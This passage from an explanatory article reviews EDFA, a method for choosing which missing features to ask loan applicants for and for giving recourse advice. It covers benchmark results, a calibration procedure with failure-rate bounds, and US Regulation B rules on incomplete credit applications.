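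The rule counts how many features might become useful to change. It doesn't estimate the expected saving in effort or compare it with the cost of asking, so it would not calculate the 1.9 in the loan example. Galwaduge and Samarabandu chose the costs themselves, mostly in tiers of 1, 2 and 5.

A more serious problem is that changing a spouse may flip the prediction without improving the outcome. In the example above, a borrower who missed a payment would look more solvent after giving up automatic payments. Galwaduge and Samarabandu expect that restricting advice to the blanket leaves less room for gaming the model, but they didn't measure this, and the example suggests that some blanket features are well suited to gaming. They acknowledge that spouses may be features people can't change.

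### Fewer questions, partly by design

EDFA was tested on seven datasets against three existing acquisition methods, DIME, EDDI and GSMRL. The table compares the average number of features EDFA acquired with the range across those three methods.

| Dataset | Acquired by EDFA | Acquired by the baselines | Features in the blanket | Features in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 2 | 15.1 to 15.9 | 2 | 20 |
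| HELOC (home equity credit) | 4 | 17.6 to 18 | 5 | 22 |
| Diabetes 130 | 10 | 29 to 29.6 | 11 | 39 |
| Taiwan Credit | 7 | 16.2 to 18 | 7 | 23 |
| GMSC (borrowers in distress) | 2 | 6.3 to 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Adult Income | 3 | 7.6 to 8 | 6 | 13 |
| ACS Income | 5 | 7 | 5 | 10 |

EDFA can only acquire features in the blanket, so on German Credit it could ask for at most two, a limit Galwaduge and Samarabandu acknowledge. The three baselines didn't have this restriction, but a version of EDFA that picks blanket features at random provides a partial check. It did about as well as the full method on most datasets, though it fell behind at some stages on HELOC and Taiwan Credit. Most of the reduction therefore seems to come from the blanket rather than the order of the questions.

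EDFA was about as accurate as the baselines. On the six datasets where it found enough advice to measure, its advice changed between 1.1 and 1.6 features on average, compared with about 2 to 2.4 for the baselines. But the baselines found more recourse options, and the total distance people had to move was smaller with EDFA on only three of the six.

EDFA found almost no recourse on GMSC, the GiveMeCredit data. The blanket has three features, and changing them almost never flips the prediction. Recourse does exist on this data, since Kanamori and colleagues found working advice there for borrowers with missing incomes.

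### Advice before all the answers are in

A system may want to give advice after only a few questions. As mentioned earlier, Galwaduge and Samarabandu limit how often such advice fails by testing it on a calibration group, whose features are all known. The full procedure is:

1. Run the acquisition method on each person and record the advice at every step.
2. Choose a threshold τ for uncertainty, which is 1 minus the probability the model gives to its predicted class. For each person, take the advice from the first step at which uncertainty is at most τ.
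3. Count a failure if either the prediction or the advice no longer holds once all the features are known.
4. From the observed failure rate, compute an upper limit on the true rate that is wrong with probability at most δ.
5. Use the largest τ for which this upper limit is no more than the chosen risk level α.

The number of people needed depends on R, the lowest failure rate observed at any threshold. A simple bound gives

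n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2(α − R)²).

With α = 0.2, δ = 0.05 and R = 0.1, this is ln(20)/(2 × 0.1²) = 3.00/0.02 = 150, the number of people mentioned earlier. With R = 0.15 it rises to about 600, and if R is 0.2 or more, no amount of data is enough. The tests used a tighter bound, under which 80 people with 8 failures would be enough to meet the 20% limit.

The results varied with the dataset and the method used to search for advice. Galwaduge and Samarabandu tested α = 0.2 and α = 0.3, with XGBoost and with a neural network.

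- On Diabetes 130, XGBoost met both levels without acquiring every feature. A search method called PROBE did so at the lowest acquisition cost.
- On HELOC, a search method called NICE missed both levels with XGBoost even after acquiring everything, while others succeeded in most cases.
- On Adult Income, XGBoost often lacked enough calibration data. With the neural network, one search method failed too often for any amount of data to help.

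In general, the neural network met the limits more often than XGBoost, and more combinations passed at 0.3 than at 0.2.

The guarantee applies to a population, so advice that works for 80 of 100 applicants meets α = 0.2 even if the 20 it fails are those with the lowest incomes. An applicant can't tell which group they are in. Advice that is valid under every imputation in the set works for each applicant whose true values are in that set, and it needs no calibration data.

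### What American lenders must do with an incomplete form

Regulation B gives lenders a procedure for requesting missing information. According to the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender that receives an application missing information the applicant could provide has 30 days to tell the applicant either its decision or what is missing. A notice of incompleteness must be in writing, list the missing information, set a deadline for providing it, and warn that the lender will not consider the application further without a reply. The lender may ask by phone first, but must send a written notice if the information is still missing. If the applicant replies in time, the lender must make a decision on the application.

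The Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* adds that lenders must use reasonable diligence to collect the information they need, for example by contacting the applicant promptly. It also lets them choose how much to require, which is far from the European principle of data minimisation. Amendments to the regulation took effect in July 2026, but the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists changes only to the parts on discrimination and special-purpose credit.

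If a form has gaps but still provides "sufficient data for a credit decision", the lender may decide without asking for the missing values. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender that then refuses credit can't give the missing information as the reason. The commentary doesn't say how to judge sufficiency. Tran and Fioretto's test, that no missing value could change the decision, would be strict. Imputing an income of 6 and deciding on that basis would be much looser.

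The regulation doesn't require recourse in either case. A lender has to name the main reasons for a refusal, but it may write "length of residence" without saying that the applicant's was too short or how much longer it would need to be.
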